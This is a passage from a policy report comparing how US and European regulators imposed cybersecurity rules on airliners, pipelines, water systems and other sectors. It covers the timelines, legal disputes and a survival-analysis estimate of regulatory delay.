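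Other governments have followed the UN approach. Oberti and colleagues note that Japan and South Korea have parallel or related rules and that China drafted a mandatory standard in line with the UN text. China published the standard in August 2024. From the first academic demonstration in May 2010, it took about ten years for the UN to adopt a binding rule and more than 14 for the rule to cover nearly all new cars in the European Union.

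### Special conditions for aircraft

Aviation regulators acted much earlier, without waiting for an attack. Previous airliners had kept the networks that passengers could use separate from those that served the aircraft's essential systems, but the Boeing 787 connected them. The FAA's general rules for airliners did not address this design, so in January 2008 the agency published a special condition for the 787. Boeing had to show that nobody could use the passenger network to interfere with the systems needed for safe flight.

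A special condition is a rule that applies to one design. The FAA can issue one when an aircraft has a "novel or unusual design feature" for which the existing standards are inadequate, and the public can comment on it. The manufacturer must meet the condition to get the aircraft certified. Writing a special condition is a much smaller task than writing a general regulation because the FAA does not have to decide what every future aircraft will need.

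According to the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the agency's cybersecurity conditions have generally required the design to isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access and to prevent malicious or accidental changes to the systems needed for safe operation. They have also generally required the manufacturer to write procedures for keeping those protections working in service.

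The conditions let the manufacturer choose the method, and GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) describes how the FAA checks it. The manufacturer proposes a way of showing compliance and supplies a risk assessment. FAA engineers examine the aircraft's network design, and the manufacturer must reduce any risks to the engineers' satisfaction. The manufacturer then assembles a prototype and tests the protections under an FAA-approved plan. If safety depends on continuing work by the airline, the airline must run a security programme for the aircraft's networks, and the FAA monitors it.

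This system has been in use for a long time by the standards of computer security, and GAO knew of no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the conditions work. Attackers may have lacked the skill or motive, and older aircraft without such protections also had fewer connections to attack.

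By the 2020s connected aircraft were no longer unusual. The FAA says it has issued a security condition for every new airliner project and every relevant design change since the 787, including 68 between 2013 and 2022. An instrument meant for exceptional cases had become the ordinary way to regulate, as had happened with TSA's emergency directives for railways. When officials write requirements one project at a time, the requirements can become inconsistent, and a manufacturer cannot be sure at the start of a design exactly what they will be.

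### Europe's general rule and the American proposal

In December 2014, the FAA asked an advisory committee to study the subject. The committee's working group included experts from industry and from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the EU. The group's recommendations were unanimous, and the committee approved its report in September 2016. The group also supplied wording for a general rule, so the FAA and EASA started with the same text.

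| Step | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approves the recommendations | September 2016 | September 2016 |
| Regulator publishes a proposal | February 2019 | August 2024 |
| Time from recommendations to proposal | 2 years 5 months | 7 years 11 months |
| Regulator adopts the general rule | July 2020 | Not by July 2026 |

EASA used the working group's wording directly in its certification specifications, the standards it uses to judge designs. EASA covered small aircraft and helicopters as well as airliners. The FAA limited its proposal to airliners and their engines and propellers because it considered its existing rules adequate for the other types. Congress had told the FAA in October 2018 to consider changing its regulations and to take account of the group's advice, but the proposal took almost six years.

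Under the proposal, a manufacturer would have to identify and assess the risks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions" and reduce them as far as safety requires. It would have to consider each system separately and in relation to the others, since an attack can spread. Only risks to the aircraft's safety would count, so a flaw in the device that takes passengers' credit cards would fall outside the rule unless an intruder could use it to reach a system that affects safety. The FAA also expects manufacturers to judge how likely an attacker is to exploit each weakness, although it is difficult to put a probability on a deliberate attack.

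A general rule would save the FAA roughly $92,000 a year, based on a rate of 68 special conditions in ten years. The agency estimates that each one takes about 170 staff hours and costs $13,498 to process. It had too little information to estimate manufacturers' savings, which may be larger. A company selling aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic must satisfy both regulators, so it gains from having a single set of requirements. The small savings for the FAA may help explain why the rule has not been a priority.

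The rule was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. On June 1 the FAA published another special condition, for Honeywell's changes to the Boeing 757-200, a much older model than the 787. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported that day that the agency had not sent a final rule to the White House for review. In July GAO was still writing about what would happen if the FAA finalised the proposal.

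There is no sign that the FAA has published the final aircraft rule since, though the later evidence is thin. The White House's list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, did not include the rule in late October. But the FAA had classed the proposal as not significant, and such rules do not ordinarily need that review, so the agency could publish the final version without it ever appearing on the list.

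The FAA is willing to turn special conditions into general rules. In June 2026 it proposed doing so for several other airliner features, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. The changes Ryan describes cover areas such as emergency exits, lavatory fire protection and thrust reversers, but not security.

The American delay matters less for aircraft than a delay of the same length would for cars, because new airliners must already meet binding security requirements through special conditions. The FAA says its proposal would maintain the level of safety that these conditions provide. GAO found that the special conditions and the proposal together covered all the practices that government and industry bodies recommend. A final rule would make the requirements more consistent and easier to predict. American cars have nothing comparable to the special conditions,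 so the lack of a general rule leaves a gap.

### Aircraft already in service

Special conditions and design rules apply when a manufacturer seeks approval for a new design or a change. For an aircraft already in service, the FAA can order owners to correct an unsafe condition by issuing an airworthiness directive. As with the Jeep recall, the regulator does not need a special rule on computer security to do this.

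In January 2025 Canada's aviation authority ordered a correction to certain Bombardier aircraft. The FAA then sent its own directive to owners and operators, and in February 2026 it published a final rule, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). Owners must fit locking features to network connections to prevent unauthorized use. The FAA invited comments after issuing the rule.

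An operator may not lawfully fly an aircraft that does not comply with an airworthiness directive, whereas the owner of a recalled Jeep could keep driving without installing the update on the USB drive. The FAA can therefore expect a much higher proportion of aircraft to get the repair than of recalled vehicles.

An attacker can disrupt aviation without breaking into an aircraft's computers, by jamming (blocking) a radio signal or spoofing it (sending a false one). Airliners near war zones have encountered both kinds of interference with satellite navigation in recent years. The FAA's proposed rule would cover harmful data that reaches an aircraft's systems, and the agency lists satellite navigation data as a possible source of weakness. But its definition of an attack expressly excludes electromagnetic jamming.

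A second GAO report, also titled *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), examined these threats in September. It found that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as dangers but had not finished assessing the risks or the possible protections. The agency also could not detect every such threat as it happened. Text messages between pilots and the FAA are poorly protected against forgery, so an attacker could, for example, send a false message cancelling an aircraft's clearance. Secure design inside the aircraft cannot fully prevent such forgery, because the sender on the ground must also be able to prove that a message is genuine. GAO said the FAA needed a plan to strengthen these checks.

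## Pipelines and drinking water in the United States

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first binding order on pipeline computer security 20 days after a criminal gang's attack led to the shutdown of the country's largest fuel pipeline. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, tried to add computer security to routine inspections in March 2023 and gave up seven months later. Both agencies relied on existing powers, but only TSA had one that Congress had written for emergencies.

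### Colonial Pipeline

For about a decade before 2021, TSA published voluntary security guidelines for pipeline companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Considerations on Regulatory Harmonization* (2026) notes that TSA did not track how many companies adopted them. The guidelines stayed voluntary after the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in February 2020 that a natural gas facility had shut down for about two days because of ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays.

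On May 7, 2021, a group called DarkSide used ransomware against Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel to the East Coast. The attack hit the company's business computers, and Colonial itself stopped the pipeline to keep the ransomware from spreading to the control systems. The 5,500-mile network stayed shut for about a week, and many filling stations in the south-east ran out of fuel.

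TSA issued its first directive on May 27. According to the Federal Register, it required pipeline operators to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, and assess their own weaknesses. None of this called for new equipment, which probably helped TSA write the order quickly.

TSA used an emergency power dating from 2001, on which it later based its railway directives. This power lets TSA act without public comment and, according to TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D*, without the prior approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security. TSA could therefore have issued a similar directive after the gas facility shut down in 2020, or years earlier, but it did so only in May 2021, after an incident that millions of drivers had noticed.

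### From fixed measures to required outcomes

The second directive, issued on July 19, 2021, was much more demanding. According to the Federal Register's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), operators had to take specified measures against cyberattack, which TSA drew from CISA's recommendations and from guidelines by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body. They also had to plan how to recover from an attack and have their network design reviewed.

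Operators said they could not carry out parts of the directive as written. Many of its measures were better suited to office computers, which a company can restart overnight, than to equipment that controls the flow of gas or fuel around the clock. Pipelines also differ in age and design, so a measure that was simple for one company could be impractical for another.

Suppose an order gives a company 30 days to install a software fix on the computer that runs a compressor station, and installing it means stopping the station. If the next planned stoppage is four months away, the company must interrupt the gas supply, break the order, or ask TSA to accept an alternative. It would have to make that request for every such computer.

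In July 2022 TSA replaced the directive with a version that TSA (2022) described as performance-based rather than prescriptive, and said it had written with extensive input from industry. Each operator now draws up a plan for achieving required outcomes and submits it to TSA for approval. The plan must cover:

- separating networks, so that the pipeline can keep running safely if someone breaks into the business computers;
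- controlling who has access to critical systems;
- monitoring those systems continuously for signs of an attack;
- dealing with known software flaws, by installing fixes or by other means if a fix would disrupt operations.

The company in the example could now restrict access to the compressor station's computer until the planned stoppage, and explain this in its plan. The requirement to separate networks also addresses the problem at Colonial, where trouble in the business network was enough to stop the flow of fuel.

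Like the railway directives, the 2022 version is partly a management rule, since much depends on whether TSA's staff can judge the plans. But the episode also shows that emergency orders can make mistakes easier to correct. TSA chose a poor method in July 2021, and because each directive lasts only a year, it had an occasion and the means to correct the mistake within twelve months. By contrast, the NRC took seven years just to answer the nuclear industry's petition about its computer security rule.

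### The unfinished permanent rule

TSA has kept the requirements in force by renewing them. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) took effect in July 2024. A new version replaced it in May 2025, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by Dragos, a company that sells security for control systems. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways since the original two.

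Meanwhile, TSA has been working on an ordinary regulation. It asked for early comments in 2022 and published a proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, on November 7, 2024.

| Step | Date | Time since the Colonial attack |
|---|---|---|
| First directive | May 2021 | 20 days |
| Second directive, with fixed measures | July 2021 | 2 months |
| Version with required outcomes | July 2022 | 1 year 2 months |
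| Proposed regulation | November 2024 | 3 years 6 months |
| Regulation still not final | June 2026 | 5 years 1 month |

The proposal would cover 115 pipeline systems and facilities, 73 freight railways, 34 passenger railways and transit agencies, and 71 bus companies. The bus companies would mainly have to report incidents. Operators of the higher-risk pipelines and railways would need a full programme with three parts. Each operator would compare its security every year with a target based on NIST's framework. It would keep a TSA-approved plan naming the people responsible and the measures they take. It would also have the measures assessed on a set schedule by people independent of those who run them.

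TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $7.3 million for each of the 293 companies and agencies. The average for those with full programmes would be higher because the bus companies have so little to do.

The comment period closed on February 5, 2025, two weeks after President Trump took office. A month later Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to TSA to ask about its plans for the rule. He asked whether the framework was "appropriately balanced between security imperatives and operational realities", according to the letter quoted in Livesay (2025), *House Homeland Security Chairman Green requests information from TSA*. The Congressional Research Service thinks the administration's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay and narrow the rule.

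The timing may have mattered a good deal. The Coast Guard, which is part of the same department, published its final cybersecurity rule for ports and ships on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration, and that rule is now in force.

Companies also complain about overlap. A pipeline terminal at a port might have to report one attack to the Coast Guard "without delay", to CISA within 24 hours under TSA's rule, and to CISA again within 72 hours under another regulation, which CISA has proposed for some 316,000 organisations. The Congressional Research Service could not determine how many sites would face all three duties. TSA has little reason to hurry as long as it can renew the directives, although the appeals court that upheld its railway directives warned against using such directives to run elaborate programmes permanently.

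### EPA's memorandum

EPA's powers over drinking water come mainly from the Safe Drinking Water Act. In most of the country, state agencies enforce the act on EPA's behalf. At least every few years, usually every three, state inspectors carry out a sanitary survey, an on-site check of a water system's sources, equipment and operation. They look for problems such as a cracked storage tank or a badly run treatment process.

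On March 3, 2023, EPA sent the states a memorandum on sanitary surveys of water systems. If a system used computers to control its pumps, valves or treatment, inspectors had to evaluate the security of those computers. States could do this during the survey or through an equivalent programme of their own. Poor security could count as a deficiency, just as a cracked tank could.

Because inspectors already visited the sites, EPA did not need a new inspectorate or a new law to carry out the idea. But the water industry opposed it from the start. NACWA, an association of wastewater utilities, reports in *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) that national water associations had asked EPA in a January letter to drop the approach, which they considered ineffective and burdensome.

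On April 17, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to strike down the memorandum. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complained that it would raise water bills in small towns, according to ASDWA's *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023). Two industry groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined the case on the states' side.

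### The legal arguments

EPA argued that its memorandum only clarified an existing requirement. Federal regulations already required states to review a water system's equipment and operation, and a computer that controls a pump is part of both. EPA therefore reasoned that states had always had to check whether the computer was secure enough to deliver safe water. This mattered because an agency does not need to invite public comment before interpreting an existing regulation.

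The states replied that EPA was evading the required procedure by calling a new rule an interpretation. *State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule* (2023), by the law firm Wiley, quotes their complaint that EPA "now claims it has had this authority all along". Inspectors had not previously treated computer security as a standard part of the survey, but the memorandum required them to do so.

They also argued that Congress had already decided how to regulate the subject. In 2018 it required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including the security of their computers, but left smaller systems out. EPA's memorandum covered those smaller systems too. The water associations added that Congress had chosen to help small systems with advice and money because those systems could not afford to comply with rules.

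Regulatory Oversight's *EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations* (2023) describes several practical objections in the July briefs. State inspectors were trained in water treatment and mostly lacked the expertise to judge a computer network. A survey every three to five years would miss new threats. State public records laws might force officials to disclose the weaknesses they found, which would help attackers.

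EPA's reading of "equipment" was reasonable, since it is hard to see why a pump's motor should count and its controller should not. But the states had a strong procedural case, because thousands of water systems faced new scrutiny and neither they nor the inspectors had been able to comment through the normal process. The 2018 law was also a problem for EPA, because in it Congress had expressly addressed computer security and set a threshold. The objection that surveys were infrequent was weaker, since an occasional check is better than none.

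The court suspended the memorandum on July 12. It never decided who was right, because EPA withdrew the memorandum on October 11. Fox (2023) gave the litigation as the reason in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*.

### Why TSA's orders survived

The most important difference between TSA and EPA was their legal power. The states' main procedural complaint was that EPA had skipped public comment. Nobody could make that complaint against TSA, because its statute required it to skip comment. EPA had no comparable emergency power over water systems' computers, so it had to find a duty to protect them in regulations written for other purposes.

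The number of regulated bodies also mattered. TSA designates the critical pipelines and notifies each operator individually, so it could consult them and change measures they found impractical. The Safe Drinking Water Act applies to nearly 144,000 public water systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). They range from city utilities with millions of customers to trailer parks with 25 residents. A pipeline company can hire security engineers and recover the cost from large customers, while a village water system may have one part-time operator.

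EPA could not inspect so many water systems itself, so its memorandum put duties on state governments, whereas TSA's directives put them on companies. The states were unusually strong opponents because they could object that the federal government was changing their work without asking them, and their attorneys general were ready to sue. Pipeline companies seem to have preferred negotiating the 2022 version of TSA's directives to going to court.

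A railway and an airport, however, both sued over TSA's emergency requirements and lost. EPA might also have defeated its opponents if it had had TSA's statute. The size of the water sector is probably the better explanation for why Congress has not given EPA a similar statute. Willson (2026), in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, reports that lawmakers' reluctance to burden the smallest systems had blocked minimum standards for most of two decades.

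TSA also faced more public pressure than EPA. It acted while people were queuing for petrol, whereas no attack had recently cut off an American city's water when EPA issued its memorandum.

### Aliquippa

On November 25, 2023, a little over six weeks after the withdrawal, attackers from a group linked to Iran took over a controller at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania. They had chosen equipment from an Israeli manufacturer. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that workers had to stop pumping at one station and run the system by hand. The water stayed safe to drink.

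The attack needed little skill. The same group broke into similar controllers elsewhere because the owners had connected them to the internet and kept the default password. An inspector with a short checklist could have found both problems.

The memorandum would probably not have prevented the attack on Aliquippa, even without the lawsuit. If states had spread their surveys evenly over three years, inspectors would have reached only about a quarter of water systems between March and late November 2023, and some of those systems would still have been working on repairs. The more serious problem is that EPA had nothing to replace the memorandum with, so inspectors would not reach the other three quarters later either.

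### What binds water systems now

In 2018 Congress passed the main binding requirement, section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act. A community water system (one that serves the same homes all year) with more than 3,300 customers must assess its risks, including deliberate attacks on its computers, and then write an emergency response plan. Every five years it must review both and certify to EPA that it has done so.

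The section covers about 9,400 of the 49,500 community water systems. The rest fall below its threshold, but they serve only 7% of customers. The greater weakness is that the section sets no minimum standard of protection. A utility can comply by recording that its controllers are badly protected and planning what to do if somebody attacks them.

EPA said in 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of section 1433. The agency took at least 100 enforcement actions under the section between 2020 and 2024. In a separate check of 1,062 large systems, EPA's inspector general found that 97, serving 26.6 million users, had critical or high-risk security weaknesses.

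Small drinking water systems and all wastewater systems have no equivalent federal duty to assess their computer security. At GAO's request, EPA reviewed its powers and concluded that the drinking water and clean water laws significantly limit its ability to address this gap. Its programme for the sector therefore depends on voluntary cooperation and on help from CISA. The administration has asked to cut 2027 funding by about 65% for the CISA work that includes technical help to utilities and other infrastructure owners.

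### The attacks of 2026

In April 2026 federal agencies warned that groups linked to Iran were again attacking industrial controllers, including types that water utilities commonly use. On July 26 and 27 a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. By July 30 utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) listed flooding and loss of water pressure among the effects. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

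Nobody has published a full count, and Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026) cautions against adding up the available figures, because some count reports to the FBI and others count affected systems or exposed devices. The FBI and EPA did not name the attackers, but investigators suspected Iran.

One of the victims was Braham, a Minnesota city of fewer than 2,000 people, where attackers shut down the controls of the treatment plant and well. Officials asked residents to save water until staff restored the system hours later. Braham is too small for section 1433 to apply. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the attackers had exploited failures in basic precautions that specialists had known about for decades.

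Two bills in Congress would create binding standards. Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, in August. It would let EPA set standards that vary with the size of the system, assess utilities and order them to fix serious weaknesses. States with enough capacity could take over enforcement. The bill would also protect utilities' submissions from disclosure and add $300 million a year to federal water funds for cybersecurity. It would give EPA the clear authority it lacked in 2023 and address two of the practical objections from the lawsuit.

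The other bill, H.R. 2594, dates from April 2025 and copies the arrangement for the power grid. An industry organisation would write the standards and EPA would approve them. AWWA supports this approach and had already called for it in 2023, when it backed the states and said that sanitary surveys were "not the right tool for the job" (AWWA 2023). It therefore opposed EPA's method, but not all binding rules.

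The Congressional Research Service points out that the comparison with the grid is imperfect. A failure in one part of the grid can spread across several states, which is a good reason for common standards, but most water systems are not connected to each other. Still, a single attack on a large city's water could affect millions of people.

Neither bill had advanced by the end of August. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible, called the attacks "frightening" but said utilities needed more resources. Her committee had unanimously approved a broader water bill in July that would fund cybersecurity without setting standards for it, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026).

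Utilities have meanwhile looked for help elsewhere. Teale (2026) reported in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* that the Water Watch Center, which opened in August to assist them, had heard from more than 100 water systems by late November. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the systems EPA regulates.

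## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Water systems still have no federal minimum standard for computer security, while pipeline companies received a binding order 20 days after the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The table compares these two sectors with the others. A dash marks an entry that does not apply or is not public.

| Case | Triggering incident | First detailed text | Public demonstration | First official guidance | First binding rule | Full compliance due | First enforcement |
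|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | September 11 attacks | Industry (NEI) | January 2003 | Late 2005 | February 2002 (order), March 2009 (regulation) | 2017 | 2013 (inspections, no fines) |
| North American grid | 2003 blackout | Industry (NERC) | September 2007 | August 2003 (from NERC) | January 2008 | From 2010; July 2016 for Version 5 | By 2011 (fines) |
| US medical devices | None | FDA | 2008 | October 2014 | December 2022 | March 2023, new applications only | 2017 (critical letter) |
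| European cars | – | UN task force | May 2010 | – | June 2020 | July 2024 | – |
| US cars | Jeep hack | Industry (SAE) | May 2010 | October 2016 | None | – | July 2015 (recall) |
| US airliners | None | FAA | None | – | January 2008 (Boeing 787 only) | At certification | – |
| US pipelines | Colonial attack | TSA | May 2021 | About 2011 | May 2021 (order) | – | – |
| US drinking water | None | EPA | November 2023 | – | None | – | – |

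Water counts as having no rule. EPA withdrew its 2023 memorandum, and the 2018 law requires larger water systems to assess their risks but doesn't set a level of protection. The Commerce Department's rule on Chinese and Russian car technology doesn't count either, because it only restricts suppliers.

The order of events differs from case to case. The NRC issued a binding order before anyone had demonstrated an attack at a nuclear plant, and NHTSA oversaw a recall before it had published any advice. The cases differ most in enforcement. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) lists the grid standards among the few cybersecurity regimes with binding financial penalties.

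The three sectors took almost the same time to go from demonstration to full compliance: about 14 years for nuclear plants (January 2003 to 2017), 14 years and 2 months for European carmakers (May 2010 to July 2024), and about 15 years for makers of medical devices (2008 to 2023), though only for new products. The NRC wrote its regulation sooner than the others but gave companies eight years to comply, whereas Congress gave device makers three months. The similar totals may be a coincidence, but they are a reason not to judge a regulator's speed by the date of its rule alone.

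### Estimating the delay when some cases are unfinished

An average of the finished cases would leave out American cars, the longest wait so far, and so make regulators look faster than they are. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least until the end of the trial. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method of survival analysis, counts each patient only for as long as researchers observed them.

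Here, a sector "survives" until it gets a permanent rule, meaning a statute, regulation or approved mandatory standard that requires protection across the sector. Each time a sector gets one, the calculation multiplies the previous estimate by the fraction of waiting sectors that did not. Sectors still without a rule in June 2026 drop out at the length of time they had waited by then. American airliners are excluded because nobody had publicly demonstrated an attack on their avionics, so their wait has no start date.

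| Case | Waiting time | Outcome | Sectors still in the count | Estimated share without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4 months (September 2007 to January 2008) | Rule | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| Water | 2 years 7 months (from November 2023) | Unfinished | 6 | 86% |
| Pipelines | 5 years 1 month (from May 2021) | Unfinished | 5 | 86% |
| Nuclear | 6 years 2 months (January 2003 to March 2009) | Rule | 4 | 86% × 3/4 = 64% |
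| European cars | 10 years 1 month (May 2010 to June 2020) | Rule | 3 | 64% × 2/3 = 43% |
| Medical devices | About 14 years (2008 to December 2022) | Rule | 2 | 43% × 1/2 = 21% |
| US cars | 16 years 1 month (from May 2010) | Unfinished | 1 | 21% |

The median delay is ten years and one month, when the estimate first falls below half. Using only the four finished cases would give a median of about eight years, halfway between the nuclear and European car figures.

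Seven cases are too few to support firm conclusions. A standard 95% interval around the 43% figure runs from about 6% to 78%, and even that is too narrow because the formula treats the cases as independent. The two car cases start from the same experiment, and most of the agencies answer to the same Congress and White House. The method also assumes that water and pipelines will get permanent rules at the same rate as the sectors that waited longer. That is doubtful for water, because lawmakers have long resisted burdening small water systems.

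The result also depends heavily on what is counted.

| Counting from | Counting to | Cases | Share with a rule within a year | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration in the sector | Permanent rule | 7 | 14% | 10 years |
| Demonstration in the sector | Any binding rule, including orders | 7 | 43% | 10 years |
| The same, with US airliners added | Any binding rule, including orders | 8 | 50% | 4 months |
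| January 2003 for every sector | Permanent rule | 7 | 0% | 20 years |

In the second and third rows, a rule that came before any demonstration counts as a delay of zero. Adding one such case, the airliners, moves the median from ten years to four months. The last row counts every sector's delay from the worm at Davis-Besse, on the view that it was a warning to all of them, and this doubles the original figure. That start date is harsh on carmakers, since researchers had not yet demonstrated an attack on a car, but it is reasonable if regulators are expected to learn from each other's incidents.

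The sample is also limited to sectors that somebody tried to regulate. Including the unfinished cases only partly corrects for this, because sectors where nobody tried are still missing, and nobody has a list of them. If there were three such sectors, each 16 years past its first demonstration and still without a rule, the estimated share without a rule would never fall below 51%, so there would be no median. The ten-year figure therefore describes sectors where regulation was already a real possibility, and it is too optimistic for an industry chosen at random.

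### Harm and political attention

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. According to Birkland (2009), attacks and disasters with mass casualties create domestic political pressure to "do something". In lecture slides on disasters, Birkland proposes that how much attention an event gets depends on factors including media coverage, damage and deaths, and how widely people feel the effects.

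The cases broadly fit this. The NRC issued its order less than six months after September 11, and TSA acted 20 days after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Where the public had seen only demonstrations of attacks, binding rules took ten years for European cars and 14 years for medical devices, and American cars still have none.

However, the event doesn't have to involve the kind of attack that the rule addresses. The September 11 attacks and the 2003 blackout both led to computer security rules, though neither was an attack on computers. Harm isn't always enough, either. Birkland says he left hurricanes out of his examples of disasters that changed policy because only one, Andrew in 1992, influenced state policy as much as the others he shows. The attacks on water systems in July 2026 reached at least seven states, but Congress had not advanced either bill on binding standards by the end of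 August. This is less surprising by Birkland's measures, since the damage was slight and at least one of the victims was a very small town.

Airliners are the clearest exception. The FAA acted in 2008 without any attack or demonstration, because Boeing had submitted a design that the agency's rules did not cover.

### Powers, texts and opponents

Emergency powers explain how quickly an agency can act once it decides to, but not why it decides to. TSA had its power for almost 20 years before using it on pipelines. Such powers may also delay permanent rules, because TSA can renew its directives and the FAA can write another special condition. Both agencies proposed general rules years ago and still haven't finished them.

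The power to withhold a licence or approval makes companies follow guidance, as device makers followed the FDA's. But the FDA already had that power in 2008, and in 2012 its reviewers were still not considering deliberate attacks. An agency has to recognise a danger before its approval process can help prevent it. NHTSA had recognised the danger by 2015, but it has no power to withhold approval.

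Text that industry has already agreed on can help a regulator act faster, but it evidently isn't enough on its own. Aviation is an unusually good test because EASA and the FAA received the same wording from the same committee in September 2016. EASA adopted it in three years and ten months, and the FAA had still not adopted it after nearly ten years. On the grid, agreed text did help, because FERC could approve standards that NERC had filed before the Aurora test. However, those standards also let utilities decide that they had nothing critical to protect.

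The number of companies matters too. EPA's drinking water law covers about 1,250 times as many systems as TSA's proposed pipeline regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) points out that an agency with many sites and little money cannot approve every safety plan in advance. Its example is fish processing, where Canada's regulator requires approval beforehand and the FDA, which has less money, reviews plans during inspections.

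Atkins and Lawson (2021), in *An Improvised Patchwork*, interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers about partnerships between government and infrastructure companies. They found that success depended mainly on how the threat affected companies' operations and how much pressure regulators applied, though competition within the industry also mattered. They studied how well the partnerships worked, not how soon a binding rule came, but their finding about operations fits pipelines, where Colonial lost a week's business. A small number of companies does not guarantee a rule, since a few large manufacturers make most American cars and have no binding security standard.

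Litigation ended one rule, EPA's memorandum, but failed against TSA's orders for railways and airports. Its indirect effect may be larger. In a chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the law professor Gary Marchant describes the "ossification" of rulemaking. Agencies must do more and more analysis to satisfy Congress and survive in court, so they write fewer rules and leave old ones unrevised. He names NHTSA as an agency that appears to have retreated from rulemaking altogether. This is probably the best available explanation for why the United States still has no cybersecurity rule for cars, although researchers showed they could break into one remotely the same year the chapter came out.

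### Is technology moving too fast for the law?

Marchant argues more broadly that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down. He adds that lawmakers often write as if nothing will change. In 1990, for example, the US Congress set penalties for smoggy areas based on how far they exceeded a particular ozone limit, although the same law required EPA to review that limit every five years. EPA changed it in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. NERC has a similar difficulty with cloud computing, because it wrote its standards on the assumption that a utility can point to each device it protects. The NRC avoided the problem by listing the kinds of harm that plants must prevent rather than methods of attack.

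The cases give less support to the idea that rapid technological change causes the delay. The attackers at Aliquippa used a default password, and the Jeep's maker had left a port open by mistake. Specialists had understood both weaknesses for years. EASA and the FAA dealt with the same aircraft technology, so the difference between them must come from the institutions.

Marchant's preferred remedy is soft law, meaning guidance, voluntary standards and codes of conduct. In a later essay on AI, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he concedes that it may be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Its record in these cases is mixed. The FDA's guidance changed what manufacturers submitted, while TSA did not track how many pipeline companies had adopted its guidelines. The FDA could withhold approval and TSA could not, so soft law seems to work best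 when the agency also has some binding power over the same companies.

### Measuring success

Adopting a security rule does not necessarily reduce attacks. Officials often call their security rules performance-based, which implies that they can measure the result. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, found that the case for such rules is still largely theoretical, even outside computer security. His summary of that work in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, describes how Volkswagen evaded an emissions standard for seven years. It also describes medicine bottles that passed a child-resistance test but were so hard for adults to open that some left the caps off.

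Dempsey (2022), in *Cybersecurity Regulation*, uses the same child-resistant bottles to show why security is different. The rule requires their caps to resist 85% of a group of 200 small children for five minutes. Nobody is prepared to write a rule that requires a pipeline company to keep out 85% of attackers. Dempsey therefore rejects TSA's description of its 2022 pipeline directive as performance-based and regards it as mainly a management rule.

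Coglianese and Lazer recommend management rules where the regulator cannot cheaply measure results and companies differ too much for one technical solution, as in computer security. Their evidence comes from food and chemicals:

- After the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to analyse and control their own hazards, Salmonella in its samples fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product.
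- Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But the first of the two federal accident-prevention rules dates from 1992, so it cannot explain the whole decline.
- Massachusetts companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999 under a planning law. Toxic emissions fell by more than the national average, but they also did so in many nearby states without such a law.

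Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these comparisons do not control for other causes. Compliance was also poor. The USDA found significant violations in 44 of the 47 plants it examined in depth. The food results suggest that even a badly followed planning rule may do some good, though meat inspectors had a measurable outcome, the amount of bacteria. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* of safety regulation found no systematic research on which type of rule works best for which problem.

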